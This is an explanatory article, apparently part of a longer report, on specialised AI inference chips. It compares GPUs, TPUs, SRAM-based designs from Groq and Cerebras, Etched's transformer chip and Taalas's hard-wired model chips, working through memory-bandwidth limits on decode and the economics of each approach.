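A GPU spends energy on moving data as well as on instruction overhead and arithmetic. Only about a fifth of the energy that the H100 uses per operation goes on arithmetic, so a chip that spent energy on nothing else would be nearly five times as efficient. No real chip could reach this, because moving data always takes some energy, but a designer who can shorten the distance that data travels could gain more than 20 per cent. By Dally's figures, reading a 32-bit number from a larger memory elsewhere on the chip takes 50 pJ, ten times as much as from a small memory beside the multipliers but only about a thirteenth as much as from DRAM.

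Dally's own slides show a much larger gap in efficiency, but most of it probably has little to do with being dedicated to transformers. An experimental NVIDIA chip for transformers performed 95.6 trillion operations a second per watt, about ten times the H100's 9 trillion. The test chip computed in four bits instead of eight, and half of its input numbers were zeros. It also ran at 0.46 volts, which saves a great deal of energy but slows the clock to less than a tenth of its top speed. With an area of 0.153 square millimetres, it was far too small to include HBM or fast links to other chips.

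Some computer architects are more optimistic than Dally and argue that an AI-specialised chip made at 12 nanometres could outperform the A100 and the H100, which NVIDIA makes on much newer processes. Nobody has sold such a chip at scale, and comparisons between commercial chips show smaller differences. In 2023 Google's engineers compared their TPU v4 with the A100, a GPU of the same generation. The TPU was 1.2 to 1.7 times as fast, and the A100 used 1.3 to 1.9 times as much power. Even if Google's own comparison is accurate, the gain is far smaller than the first TPU's 29-fold gain over a CPU.

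Amazon's Trainium3 shows a similar pattern. EconoTimes' *AWS Trainium3 Leads Nvidia GB300 by 4% in AgentX Benchmark* (2026) reports a test with a 744-billion-weight model in four bits. Trainium3 was 4 per cent ahead of NVIDIA's GB300 system and delivered up to 2.28 times as much performance per dollar, though NVIDIA's system began its answers sooner. Performance per dollar depends on NVIDIA's profit margin as well as on engineering, so a cheaper chip need not be a better design. Diakov's *Nvidia widens 5x cost advantage as new benchmarks show lead* reports that NVIDIA had a fivefold cost advantage over Google's TPUs, but the comparison left out the TPU v7, then the newest.

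Large buyers don't behave as if any of these designs had an overwhelming advantage. Wing's *Why the Best GPU Doesn't Always Win*, an investor's analysis, points out that Anthropic runs Claude on TPUs, Trainium and NVIDIA GPUs at once. Chip shortages may explain part of that, but a company would find it hard to justify using three designs if one were ten times as efficient as the others.

### The accelerator wall

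Other specialised chips have a longer record. Fuchs and Wentzlaff, in *The Accelerator Wall*, examined how much of their improvement came from better design and how much from better transistors. They collected data sheets for 1,612 CPUs and 1,001 GPUs and used them to model what a chip could do given its manufacturing process, size, clock speed and power. Dividing the actual improvement of a specialised chip by the modelled improvement gives what they call the chip specialisation return:

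chip specialisation return = total gain / gain from physical properties

A return of 1 means all the gain came from better or more numerous transistors, while a return of 2 means designers also got twice as much out of the same transistors.

| Application | Total gain | Specialisation return |
|---|---|---|
| Bitcoin chips, speed per unit of area | 510× | 1.7 |
| Video decoding chips, speed | up to 64× | below 1 for the fastest |
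| GPUs in five video game tests, 2011–2017 | 4.2–5.9× | 0.95–1.44 |

The most striking case is Bitcoin mining, where transistors accounted for a factor of 307 in a total improvement of 510 times, and the specialisation return didn't improve in the last two years of the data. Fuchs and Wentzlaff conclude that a given computation can be fitted onto a given set of transistors in only a finite number of ways. Once designers have found the good ones, further progress depends on manufacturing.

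The Bitcoin and video results start from chips that were already specialised, so they exclude the initial gain from moving off general-purpose processors. They are relevant here because AI has already made that move. They suggest that successive generations of a transformer-only chip would improve not much faster than their transistors. The first such chip could still gain something over a GPU, because moving to a narrower kind of chip may bring a smaller initial gain.

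Neural networks may also give chip designers more room for improvement than Bitcoin mining does. A post on Computer Architecture Today attributes the poor returns from specialised Bitcoin chips partly to the simplicity of the task, a fixed function with an obvious hardware design. In AI, engineers can change the calculation to suit the chip, as they did by lowering its precision. Dally's breakdown attributes most of the thousandfold gain to formats and instructions, which seems to contradict the accelerator wall. The two conflict partly because Fuchs and Wentzlaff count every additional transistor as a physical gain. NVIDIA needed many more transistors to build its matrix units, so their method would attribute more of the gain to manufacturing than Dally does.

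### Why faster arithmetic does little for decode

These gains all come from more efficient arithmetic, which matters less when the chip is waiting for memory, as it usually is during decode. NHR PerfLab's *Why Matrix Processing* (2025) calls multiplying two large matrices "the architect's dream" and multiplying a matrix by a single list of numbers, as decode does for one user, "the architect's nightmare".

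When LLaMA-3 70B runs on a B200 in NVFP4, its 70 billion weights take up 39.4 gigabytes, at 4.5 bits each. Producing one token takes about 140 billion operations, two for each weight. SemiAnalysis' *AI Chips for LLM Inference* lists the B200 with 180 gigabytes of memory, a bandwidth of 8 terabytes a second and 9,000 trillion four-bit operations a second. The chip therefore has to do about 1,100 operations for each byte it reads from memory to keep its multipliers busy.

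Suppose each user has a text of about 4,000 tokens, with a KV cache of 1.3 gigabytes. Each decode step reads the weights once for the whole batch and the cache once for every user:

tokens per second = batch size × bandwidth / (weights + batch size × cache)

The next table gives the results under ideal conditions, leaving out the small amount of arithmetic in attention itself.

| Work | Data read | Operations per byte | Memory time | Arithmetic time |
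|---|---|---|---|---|
| One decode step, 1 user | 41 GB | 3.4 | 5.1 ms | 0.016 ms |
| One decode step, 100 users | 169 GB | 83 | 21 ms | 1.6 ms |
| Prefill of 2,000 tokens | 39 GB | 7,100 | 4.9 ms | 31 ms |

A single user gets at most about 200 tokens a second. With 100 users, the chip produces about 4,700 tokens a second in total, but each user gets only 47.

For a single user, doubling the speed of the multipliers would shorten the arithmetic by 0.008 milliseconds in a step that takes 5.1 milliseconds, while doubling the bandwidth would halve the step's duration. In prefill, doubling the speed of the multipliers would make the work nearly twice as fast.

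Even with 100 users, arithmetic takes less than a tenth as long as reading memory. Adding users would not close this gap, because each one adds 1.3 gigabytes of cache to read along with 140 billion operations. The chip can therefore never perform more than 140/1.3, or about 108, operations per byte read, which is a tenth of the ratio at which arithmetic becomes the limit. If the caches were negligible, about 320 users would reach that limit. Arithmetic speed therefore limits large-batch decode only when texts are short or the model has a compact cache.

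Larger, faster memory can raise a chip's throughput even when its arithmetic speed stays the same. NVIDIA's H100 and H200 contain the same logic die, as the IFP explains, but SemiAnalysis lists the H100 with 80 gigabytes of memory at 3.35 terabytes a second and the H200 with 141 gigabytes at 4.8. Wing reports that the H200's memory multiplied throughput on a 70-billion-weight Llama model by up to 1.9. Bandwidth rose only 1.4 times, so the larger capacity probably accounts for much of the remaining gain. With the weights in eight bits, the H100 has about 10 gigabytes left for caches and the H200 has about 70, so the H200 can run far larger batches.

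Measured systems show the same trade-off between total speed and speed per user. Nexithon Technologies' *Inference Benchmarks Are Incomparable. Goodput Is the Fix* (2026) cites results for NVIDIA's Vera Rubin NVL72, a rack of 72 Rubin GPUs. Handling five requests at once, the system produced 804 tokens a second, or 161 for each user. Handling 1,536 at once, it produced 48,929 tokens a second, but only 32 for each user, and one request in ten waited more than nine seconds for its first token.

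Software can reduce the memory problem on ordinary GPUs. Peake describes speculative decoding, in which a method that needs little computation guesses the next few tokens and the large model checks them all in one pass. The chip then reads the weights once for several tokens instead of once for each, as it would when serving a small batch of users. The gain depends on how many guesses are right.

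### Keeping the weights on the chip

A designer can also replace HBM with SRAM, the faster memory that sits on the processor itself. The start-up Groq built its chips around this idea. NVIDIA has since licensed the design and hired much of Groq's team, in a deal that Peake values at $20 billion. According to Spheron's *NVIDIA Groq 3 LPU Explained* (2026), the SRAM in NVIDIA's Groq 3 chip delivers 150 terabytes a second, compared with 22 for the HBM in a Rubin GPU.

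The chip's execution is also deterministic (Peddie, 2026, *Groq 3 LPX accelerates agentic inference*), meaning that software fixes the timing of each operation before the program runs, so chips don't have to wait for data that arrives at unpredictable times. This matters in decode, where each token involves a long series of short steps and small delays add up.

The result is very fast output for a single user. 凤凰网's *英伟达宣布Groq 3 LPX全面投产* (2026), a Chinese news report, gives 3,400 tokens a second for the Groq 3 LPX system running Gemma 4 31B, a model from Google, with a text of 100,000 tokens. That was a record for the model. If the weights took up 4.5 bits each and the chips read all of them for every token, the system would have to read 59 terabytes of weights a second, nearly three times the bandwidth of one Rubin GPU. (With speculative decoding it would need less.)

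SRAM takes up far more chip area per bit than HBM, so each chip can store very little. Storing the four-bit weights of LLaMA-3 70B would take about 100 chips with as much SRAM as Google's TPU 8i. These chips would have to exchange data at every layer, and the owner would have to buy all of them to run a single copy of the model.

Cerebras, another chip company, deals with this by making one processor from a whole silicon wafer, about 21.5 centimetres on each side. Its WSE-3 has 44 gigabytes of SRAM with a bandwidth of 21,000 terabytes a second. In 2024 Cerebras reported about 2,100 tokens a second on Llama 3.1 70B, roughly ten times the ideal limit for one user on the B200 in the example above. Peake reports that OpenAI now uses Cerebras systems to serve some of its models.

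If memory bandwidth were the only limit, 21,000 terabytes a second would allow hundreds of thousands of tokens a second for a model of this size. The actual speed is much lower because, once memory is fast enough, other delays limit it, including the time data takes to cross the wafer or pass between wafers. More SRAM bandwidth would therefore do little to increase Cerebras's speed.

Capacity is a more serious drawback. After loading 39.4 gigabytes of weights, a 44-gigabyte wafer would have room for the caches of three users with 4,000 tokens each. One user with 128,000 tokens needs a 43-gigabyte cache. AI agents, which carry out long tasks by calling tools and reading the results, routinely build up texts of this length. The operator can spread the caches over more wafers or chips, but the cost per user rises quickly, whereas a GPU can store them in cheaper HBM.

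On-chip memory therefore better suits customers who will pay for speed than those who want the most tokens per dollar. Spheron repeats NVIDIA's claim that the Groq 3 chip gives 35 times the throughput per megawatt of GPUs. The claim is plausible at output speeds that a GPU can barely reach, but it's unlikely to hold for slow, large-batch work, which GPUs do efficiently. NVIDIA presents the chip as an addition to GPUs, not a replacement. According to 凤凰网, Rubin GPUs process the long context and the Groq chips generate tokens quickly for individual users.

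GPU software may also take part of this market. SemiAnalysis' *InferenceX Articles* discusses whether TileRT, a program for generating tokens with very low delay on standard GPUs, could compete with the chips from Groq, Cerebras and SambaNova. If it can, buyers will have less reason to pay for a separate kind of chip. Taalas's hard-wired chip goes further than any of these designs because it doesn't have to read its weights from memory.

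### Separate chips for prefill and decode

If prefill needs arithmetic and decode needs bandwidth, a chip that does both leaves one expensive part idle in each phase. Running them together also causes delays, because when one user submits a long document, other users wait for their next token while the chip runs its prefill.

Many operators therefore run prefill on one group of GPUs and decode on another, often with identical chips in both groups. After reading the input, the prefill group sends the KV cache to the decode group. For LLaMA-3 70B and a text of 128,000 tokens, the cache is 43 gigabytes. Sending it over a single network link of the kind in an H100 server, which carries 400 gigabits a second, would take almost a second. NVIDIA's faster links between neighbouring GPUs would take about a tenth of a second.

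Splitting the phases doesn't always help. Nexithon Technologies cites TaiChi, a serving system that its developers compared with both splitting the phases and running them on the same chips. They measured goodput, the number of requests per second that meet every delay target. Sharing chips worked better when users needed the first token quickly but could tolerate slow output afterwards, and splitting worked better in the opposite case. By combining the two arrangements, TaiChi achieved up to 40 per cent more goodput than the better of them.

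Once the groups are separate, each can have its own kind of chip. A prefill chip can use slower, cheaper memory, and a decode chip can have fewer multipliers. *SPAD*, the 2025 proposal for such a pair, estimated from simulations that they would cut hardware costs by 19 to 41 per cent compared with an H100 cluster of the same performance. That saving is worthwhile for a large operator but much smaller than the orders of magnitude people sometimes expect from specialisation. The saving also depends on the operator buying the right mix of chips, because a prefill chip is of little use when the demand is for decode.

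That mix is hard to predict. Nexithon Technologies reports that the storage company WEKA and the cloud company Nebius tested a server with eight B300 GPUs on recorded coding sessions by AI agents. When the server could keep caches only in HBM, 60 per cent of its prefill work was reprocessing text from earlier in the same session. After the companies added shared flash storage for old caches, each GPU produced 3.7 times as many tokens per hour. WEKA has a commercial interest in this result, but the amount of repeated work shows how quickly demand for prefill can fall. A company that had bought dedicated prefill chips for this workload could have found many of them idle. NVIDIA's decision to set aside its prefill chip, the Rubin CPX, is consistent with that risk.

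### Rankings that include memory and communication

Peak arithmetic speed is therefore a poor guide to how many users a chip can serve. Epoch AI has tried to replace it with an Inference Performance Index, introduced in *Changing how we measure AI chip inference performance* (Li, 2026). The index estimates how much inference a chip can do on typical agent workloads relative to NVIDIA's GB300, accounting for memory and communication between chips.

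The GB300 is 2.5 times as fast as the H100 at eight-bit arithmetic, but Nexithon Technologies puts its capacity on the index at about 25 times the H100's. A gap this large is plausible because modest improvements in memory can have very large effects when users need fast output.

In the B200 example, generating 190 tokens a second per user limits each decode step to 5.3 milliseconds, in which the chip can read 42 gigabytes. Reading the weights leaves enough time to read the caches of only two users. A chip with twice the bandwidth could read 84 gigabytes in the same time and serve 34 users, 17 times as many. At 50 tokens a second, doubling both bandwidth and capacity would raise the number of users from 92 to 215, or only 2.3 times. The measured advantage of a newer chip therefore depends heavily on the output speed the tester requires.

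This is a reason to be cautious about the largest published ratios. *Up to 30x More Work Per Watt* (Koparkar, 2026) reports NVIDIA's own measurement that Vera Rubin achieves up to 30 times the GB300's throughput per megawatt on agent workloads. Rubin has less than three times the GB300's bandwidth, and its four-bit arithmetic is also less than 30 times as fast. The 30-fold figure was probably measured at an output speed close to the GB300's limit.

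Communication can also give otherwise identical chips different capacities. The GB300 and the B300 use the same Blackwell Ultra silicon and would rank equally on arithmetic speed, but NVIDIA uses fast links to connect the GB300 in groups of 72 GPUs and the B300 in groups of eight. On the index, the GB300 has about 1.9 times the B300's capacity per GPU. Large mixture-of-experts models benefit most from such links, because their experts are spread over many GPUs and each token is sent to several experts in every layer.

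The index is a model with assumed workloads, so its exact ratios are less certain than direct measurements, but tests on real systems show gains of a similar size. Artificial Analysis replays recorded coding tasks to find how many agents a system can run per megawatt at an acceptable speed. NVIDIA reports that in the first results, the GB300 system ran up to 20 times as many agents per megawatt as the Hopper generation, which includes the H100.

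None of these gains required an architecture-specific chip. The GB300 is still a programmable GPU, with more memory, faster links and four-bit arithmetic. Its designers balanced the whole system for large language models, but its circuits can still run other networks.

The difference is already large in measures of total computing power. Li (2026), in *AI inference capacity grew 4.6× in one year*, combined the index with chip sales data and found that capacity for agent workloads had grown 4.6-fold, while eight-bit computing capacity had grown 2.6-fold. The additional factor of about 1.8 comes from memory, communication and how well they suit current models. Part of it is probably a one-off gain, because moving from groups of eight GPUs to groups of 72 removes a bottleneck that later systems no longer have.

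## Chips built for one architecture or one model

Programmable chips can already get much of the gain from better memory and faster links, so a chip that runs fewer kinds of network has to offer a further advantage. Two start-ups have tried to provide one. Etched set out to build a chip that ran only transformers, and Taalas builds chips that each run a single trained model. By the end of 2026, Etched had broadened its design to run other architectures, and AMD had bought Taalas.

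### What a transformer-only chip leaves out

In 2024 Etched announced Sohu, a chip that would run any transformer whose weights the owner loaded. It would not run the recommendation models behind Instagram's advertisements, the protein-folding model AlphaFold 2 or older image generators. The company wrote that its chips "will be useless" if a new architecture replaces transformers.

A GPU needs a lot of control logic because it must run any program its owner writes. Every transformer layer runs attention and then a feed-forward step, which consists of a few large matrix multiplications. A designer who fixes that sequence in hardware can remove most of the circuits that fetch and schedule instructions and use the space for more multipliers. The chip still needs HBM for the weights and the KV cache, on-chip memory for intermediate results, and links to other chips.

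Etched also expected Sohu to handle transformers of different sizes and with small changes to their layers, and said customers could write their own code for custom transformer layers. An outside analysis, Wafer's *breaking down Etched's Sohu*, concluded that the chip had separate grids of multipliers for attention and for feed-forward layers. Attention works with much smaller tables of numbers than feed-forward layers do, so it would leave part of a single large grid idle.

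### The speed Etched promised

Etched's main claim was that a server with eight Sohu chips would process more than 500,000 tokens a second with Llama 70B, matching 160 H100 GPUs. The comparison used eight-bit numbers, inputs of 2,048 tokens and outputs of 128. The total must include input tokens, because otherwise each chip would need to run at about 150 petaflops. On that reading, each Sohu processes 62,500 tokens a second at 140 billion operations per token, or 8.75 petaflops. Etched also claimed that the chip would keep 90 per cent of its multipliers busy, which implies a peak speed of about 9.7 petaflops.

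| | H100 | Sohu (claimed) | Ratio |
|---|---|---|---|
| Peak eight-bit speed (petaflops) | 1.98 | 9.7 | 4.9 |
| Share of the peak in use | 22% | 90% | 4.1 |
| Llama 70B tokens per second | 3,125 | 62,500 | 20 |

So about half of the claimed gain, on a logarithmic scale, came from keeping the multipliers busy. The H100's 22 per cent of peak is a weak baseline, because most of the work in the comparison is prefill, which resembles training, and training typically reaches 20 to 70 per cent. If better software raised the H100 to 50 per cent, Sohu's advantage would fall from 20 times to about nine times.

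For the other half, Etched argued that GPUs have room for many more multipliers. The H100 has 528 tensor cores with 512 multiply-add circuits each. At about 10,000 transistors per circuit, these circuits use 2.7 billion of the chip's 80 billion transistors, or just over 3 per cent. Etched concluded that programmability took up most of the rest. That doesn't follow, because the rest includes on-chip memory, memory controllers and links, which a transformer chip needs too. Five times as much arithmetic also takes about five times as much energy unless each operation uses less, and by Dally's figures removing the instructions reduces the energy per operation only slightly.

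Memory limits the speed of decode, so the company also had to explain why more multipliers would help. It proposed mixing prefill and decode in one batch. For example, the chip could process a 2,048-token input for one user together with one new token for each of 127 others. This takes 304 trillion operations and reads 212 gigabytes, or about 1,400 operations per byte, so arithmetic is the limit. The argument is sound for this workload, in which inputs are 16 times as long as outputs. It is weaker for coding agents when the operator saves old caches, because much less prefill is then needed.

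All of these figures were projections. Etched's first silicon came back from the manufacturer, TSMC, only in 2026.

### What Etched has built

Etched presented its working chip in June 2026 in *Frontier Inference Clusters* (2026). The company sells complete racks that handle both prefill and decode, and the two techniques it emphasises have little to do with transformers.

One technique in Etched's 2026 design is to run the multipliers at less than half the usual voltage. The energy needed to switch a transistor is proportional to the square of the voltage, so halving the voltage cuts the energy to about a quarter. Lower voltage also slows the circuits, so the designer has to add more of them. Etched says that other AI chips often sustain less than half of their peak speed because they slow down as they heat up, while its own chip sustains over 80 per cent on mixture-of-experts models with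 a trillion weights. Etched's 2024 argument was that the number of multipliers limits a chip's speed, but it designed the 2026 chip on the basis that power is the limit.

The other technique combines HBM and SRAM in a memory pool that all chips in a cluster share over fast links. According to 凤凰网's *AI芯片初创公司Etched估值达210亿美元 量化交易巨头Jane Street成首个客户* (2026), Etched says some communication tasks take 700 nanoseconds on its system and about 4,000 on NVIDIA's Blackwell.

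The present design is much less specialised than Sohu. A June press release, reproduced in AI Magazine's *Etched Emerges From Stealth With Working Chip*, lists DeepSeek, Qwen, Mamba and Llama among the models the chip runs.

| Part of a model | Evidence that Etched's system can run it |
|---|---|
| Ordinary attention | Runs Llama |
| Attention with a compressed KV cache | Runs DeepSeek, whose large models use it |
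| Expert layers | Runs large mixture-of-experts models |
| Non-transformer layers | Runs Mamba |

Mamba is a state-space model, one of the alternatives that Etched had said would make its chips useless. The August press release in StorageNewsletter's *Etched Raises $700 Million at a $21 Billion Valuation* (2026) also mentions "non-transformer designs". Neither the press release nor the June statement gives a speed for any named model, so Mamba may run much more slowly than a transformer. Neither document mentions the recommendation and image models that Sohu excluded.

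Etched's system is therefore best described as an inference chip specialised by phase rather than by architecture. CBINEWS's *推理芯片创企Etched再融7亿美元，估值达210亿美元* (2026) also reports that the company moved from chips for particular models to accelerators that support several architectures.

Etched shipped its first rack in July 2026 to the trading firm Jane Street and reports contracts worth more than $1 billion. Stanciuc (2026), in *Etched raises $700M at a $21B valuation led by Jane Street*, notes that Jane Street also led Etched's August funding round, so the sale is weaker evidence than one to a firm with no stake. Sequoia, another investor, says the system beats its rivals on standard comparisons of total speed and speed per user. But in July, eWeek's *Etched’s AI Chip Contracts Top $1B Ahead of First Shipments* reported that Etched had released no third-party benchmarks.

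### The case for fixing the architecture

Etched argued in 2024 that the market had become large enough for small gains to matter. If running a model costs $10 billion, an improvement of 1 per cent is worth $100 million, which was the upper end of Etched's estimate of a chip project's cost. It said the design of the best models had barely changed between GPT-2 in 2019 and Llama 3 in 2024. It also expected specialised chips to make transformers so cheap to run that rival architectures would struggle to compete. The company said it would build a chip for a rival architecture if one won anyway.

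This plan is risky because the owner has to buy the chip before knowing what next year's models will look like. If the architecture changed, a new chip would arrive years later, and the racks already installed would still hold the old one. Expert layers, compressed caches and Mamba layers have all spread since GPT-2, so models have also changed more than the 2024 post suggests.

Kleiner Perkins, an investor in Etched, says that the company widened its thesis to inference in general as the market evolved. The explanation is brief, but the decision makes engineering sense. Low voltage and faster memory help with any network that is mainly matrix multiplication, so Etched could broaden the chip without giving them up. If fixing the architecture had offered another fivefold gain, Etched would have had a strong reason to keep at least one transformer-only product. The change of plan suggests that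 the extra gain was small, or that customers wouldn't accept the risk.

### How Taalas turns weights into circuits

Taalas's chips are much more specialised than Sohu would have been, because they can't load new weights at all. A chip consists of a layer of transistors with many layers of metal wires above them. The manufacturer prints each layer by shining light through one or more patterned plates called photomasks. In a mask ROM, a type of read-only memory, the printed pattern holds the data. For instance, a connection between a wire and a transistor might mean 1, and a missing connection 0. Nobody can change the data afterwards, but each bit takes up very little space.

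Taalas stores the model's weights in this kind of memory. Taalas co-founder Ljubisa Bajic says in The Next Platform's *Taalas Etches AI Models Onto Transistors To Rocket Boost Inference* (2026) that a single transistor can store a four-bit weight and do the multiplication. He describes the circuit as fully digital but keeps the details secret.

A simple scheme could make this possible. A four-bit weight has 16 possible values, so multiplying an activation by it can give only 16 products. A chip could calculate all 16 once and send each along its own wire, one bit at a time. Each weight would then need only one transistor, connected to the wire that carries the right product. Thousands of weights in a layer use the same activation, so the same 16 products would serve all of them. The chip would still need adders to sum the results.

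Taalas's first chip, the HC1, holds all the weights of Llama 3.1 8B and has 53 billion transistors in total. It couldn't do this with ordinary on-chip memory, SRAM, which takes six transistors per bit. Eight billion four-bit weights would need 192 billion transistors for storage alone.

The chip does each multiplication where the weight is stored, so the weights never move. It passes activations from one layer's circuits to the next, and the only large data it reads is the KV cache, which it keeps in SRAM. Taalas reports more than 17,000 tokens a second for one user. To match that speed with 4.5-bit weights, a conventional chip without speculative decoding would have to read 4.5 gigabytes for every token, or 77 terabytes a second. A B200 GPU reads 8 terabytes a second, which limits it to about 1,800 tokens a second for one user.

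Generating 17,000 tokens a second takes 272 trillion operations a second, only about 3 per cent of the B200's four-bit peak, so the HC1's advantage over the GPU for a single user comes entirely from not having to fetch the weights.

### The Llama 3.1 8B chip

| Property | HC1 |
|---|---|
| Manufacturing process | TSMC, 6 nanometres |
| Area | 815 square millimetres, close to the largest printable |
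| Weights | 8 billion, in a mixture of 3 and 6 bits |
| Speed | About 17,000 tokens a second per user |
| Power | About 200 watts per card, 2,500 watts for a server with ten |

Taalas itself measured the speed, using inputs and outputs of about 1,000 tokens each, but it also put a public demonstration online. Willison (2026), in *Taalas serves Llama 3.1 8B at 17,000 tokens/second*, wrote that the demonstration responds so quickly that a video of it would look more like a screenshot.

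*The path to ubiquitous AI*, Bajic's launch post for Taalas, says the HC1 is nearly ten times as fast as the best alternative, costs a twentieth as much to build and uses a tenth of the power. The claim about speed is consistent with the B200's limit of 1,800 tokens a second. The comparison is less favourable to the HC1 if a GPU serves many users at once. Llama 3.1 8B's KV cache takes up about 0.13 megabytes per token in 16 bits, or 0.26 gigabytes for a text of 2,000 tokens. With 600 such users, a B200 could ideally produce about 30,000 tokens a second in total, though each user would get only 50. The GPU draws roughly a kilowatt, so it would produce about 30 tokens per joule, compared with 70 to 85 for the HC1. The HC1's energy advantage would then be two- or threefold instead of tenfold. It would be larger if the HC1 can work on several users' tokens in different layers at the same time,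 but Taalas gives only the speed per user.

Kaitchup's *Taalas HC1*, written by a contractor for Taalas, gives a figure of $0.0075 per million tokens for the chip, a thirteenth of what Cerebras charges for the same model. This appears to compare an estimated cost with a selling price, which also has to cover other expenses and profit.

Bajic acknowledges that the low precision makes the model somewhat worse than the same model on a GPU, but doesn't say by how much. He says the company invented a three-bit format because no low-precision format was standard when the work began. Hard-wiring doesn't require this loss, since Liu and colleagues found that three-bit models recover almost all of their accuracy with enough further training. But an operator can't replace badly rounded weights on a hard-wired chip, as they could within minutes on a GPU.

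### What the owner can still change

The SRAM allows two kinds of adjustment. The owner can set the context length, which is the amount of text the model can take into account, and can add small adapters. An adapter of the usual kind, a low-rank adaptation or LoRA, leaves the original table of weights W alone and adds a correction from two narrow tables, A and B:

output = W x + B (A x)

Here x is the list of activations. If W has 4,096 rows and 4,096 columns, it contains 16.8 million numbers. If A and B are each 16 numbers wide, the adapter contains 131,000, less than 1 per cent as many. Such an adapter can teach a model a style, a format or a specialised task, but it has much less room for new knowledge. If a weight holds about two bits of facts, as Allen-Zhu and Li estimated, an adapter with 1 per cent as many weights as Llama 3.1 8B holds at most 20 megabytes of facts, compared with 2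 gigabytes for the model.

The HC1 can't handle very long contexts either. If each weight takes up one transistor, 45 billion of the chip's transistors remain. Even if all of them were used for SRAM cells, they would hold only 0.94 gigabytes, enough for a 16-bit cache of about 7,000 tokens. Llama 3.1 8B can handle 128,000 tokens, which requires a 17-gigabyte cache. Storing the cache in 8 or 4 bits would fit two or four times as many tokens in the same memory. Long sessions with AI agents would still need either many more chips or external memory, which the HC1 was designed to avoid.

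### From a new model to a new chip

Every new model needs a new version of the chip, but most of the design stays the same. The Next Platform reports that Taalas changes only two of the metal layers. Taalas says it can go from a set of weights to working cards in two months. A foundry can in principle make the shared layers in advance and finish the wafers when the weights arrive, which may be part of how Taalas saves time.

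Taalas had to develop its whole platform alongside the first chip, so that chip doesn't test the two-month figure. Meta released Llama 3.1 8B in July 2024, 19 months before the chip appeared in February 2026. Taalas then planned to put a mid-sized reasoning model on the same platform in the spring and a frontier model on its second-generation chip, HC2, in the winter. The reasoning model would have been a fair test, but AMD mentioned neither chip when it announced in August that it had agreed to buy the company.

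Each new version costs little by the standards of the industry. Taalas says it spent $30 million, with a team of 24, to reach its first product. Its vice president of products, Paresh Kharya, says training a model costs 100 times as much as ordering a reasonable number of chips for it.

### A model with a trillion weights

The HC1 holds 8 billion weights, and Taalas expects 20 billion per chip in the next generation. Larger models have to be split across many chips.

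| Model | Weights | Chips at HC1 density | Chips at 20 billion each |
|---|---|---|---|
| Llama 3.1 8B | 8 billion | 1 | 1 |
| gpt-oss-120b | 120 billion | 15 | 6 |
| DeepSeek R1 | 671 billion | 84 | 34 |
| A model with a trillion weights | 1,000 billion | 125 | 50 |

Kharya says even models with trillions of weights would need a "few tens of chips". That is optimistic at the published densities, since two trillion weights would take 100 next-generation chips. By comparison, a trillion weights in NVFP4 take up 563 gigabytes, which fits in the memory of four B200s.

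The links between the chips needn't be fast, because each chip holds some of the layers and passes only activations to the next. With 4,096 16-bit activations per token and 17,000 tokens a second, that is about 140 megabytes a second, which an ordinary server's PCI Express connection can easily carry.

Delay in sending data between chips is harder to avoid than heavy traffic. Kaitchup cites a simulation in which DeepSeek R1, split over many hard-wired chips, produces 12,000 tokens a second per user, or one every 83 microseconds. With 34 chips in a row, each has about 2.5 microseconds to compute its result and send it on. If every transfer took 4 microseconds, as some communication tasks do on Blackwell, the transfers alone would limit each user to about 7,400 tokens a second.

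A token also occupies only one of the chips at a time. An operator with 125 chips in a row needs at least 125 tokens in progress to keep them all busy, and each user's cache needs space. Mixture-of-experts models leave more silicon idle. Nemotron 3 Super uses 12 billion of its 120 billion weights for each token, so a hard-wired version would leave nine-tenths of its circuits idle. A GPU keeps idle experts in HBM, which stores data more cheaply than a logic chip does. If Taalas really needs no extra transistor for the multiplication, its idle experts waste storage but hardly any arithmetic circuits.

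### What the masks would cost

Splitting a model across several chips also multiplies the number of photomasks, because each chip holds different weights. If each changed layer takes one mask, a Taalas version of Llama 3.1 8B needs two new masks, one for each of the two layers that change. At two masks per chip, a trillion-weight model on 125 different chips would need 250.

*Hardwired-Neurons Language Processing Units as General-Purpose Cognitive Substrates* (2025) estimates that hard-wiring gpt-oss-120b in the obvious way, with the weights built into the transistor layers, would take at least $6 billion worth of photomasks. It proposes putting the weights in the metal wires instead, so that each wire's path determines which number it represents. This packs the weights 15 times as densely, and 60 of the 70 mask layers can be identical on every chip. The shared layers include all those that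 use extreme ultraviolet light, which prints the finest patterns and needs the most expensive masks.

Together these changes reduce the cost of masks by a factor of 112, to about $54 million. The higher density would account for a factor of 15 by cutting the number of different chips, and the shared masks would account for the remaining factor of about 7.5, which is close to the ratio of 70 layers to 10. If the cost grew in proportion to the number of weights, masks for a trillion-weight model could cost up to $450 million, but they would probably cost less because the developer pays for the shared masks only once.

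The estimate is for a design on paper and covers the masks, not the chips. It still supports Taalas's decision to confine the weights to a few metal layers. It also shows that the cost of a new version depends heavily on the model's size, which is easy to miss in a demonstration with eight billion weights.

### When a fixed model is good enough

A model-specific chip is most attractive when the model is small, its task stays the same and its users value very short delays. Plausible examples are speech recognition, translation and screening messages for abuse. A model that does one of these well may remain good enough for years after better ones appear. Bajic also expects demand from AI agents, which can take hundreds of steps in a row, so delays add up, though long sessions would strain the HC1's memory. A model with one billion weights, for a device such as a robot, would need only about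 100 square millimetres of silicon at the HC1's density.

Model-specific chips are difficult to use for general-purpose assistants because developers replace the models so often. A new training run makes such a chip out of date even if the architecture stays the same. PrismML, for example, moved its compressed models from Qwen3.6 27B to Qwen3.8 27B between July and September 2026. On Taalas's own schedule, a customer who ordered a chip hard-wired with Qwen3.6 in July would have received it when a successor was already available.

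The Next Platform argues that major releases are becoming less frequent and that people grow attached to the models they use, as OpenAI found when it moved its customers to GPT-5. The attachment is real, but a company would have to keep an old model in service long enough to recover the cost of the chips, and it would lose customers who wanted the better one. The two-month cycle is a stronger argument for model-specific chips because it limits the delay before a new model is on silicon, although the owner still has to buy the new chips and discard the old ones. Whether that is profitable depends on how many tokens each chip produces before its model falls out of use.

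### AMD buys Taalas

AMD (2026) announced on 6 August that it had agreed to buy Taalas. AMD described Taalas's technology as a way to reduce the computing and memory bottlenecks of general-purpose designs, and said it would add the technology to its range of AI accelerators and develop systems that combine it with Instinct GPUs. 박 (2026) reported that the purchase was complete on 17 November. The price was about $2.9 billion in cash and shares, of which up to $1.4 billion depends on conditions.

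Futurum's *AMD Acquires Taalas to Advance AI Workload Optimization* suggests that AMD also wanted Taalas's two-month design cycle and its engineers, some of whom used to work for AMD. If so, the price is weak evidence that AMD expects a large market for model-specific chips. AMD hasn't said that it will sell chips with a customer's whole model built in.

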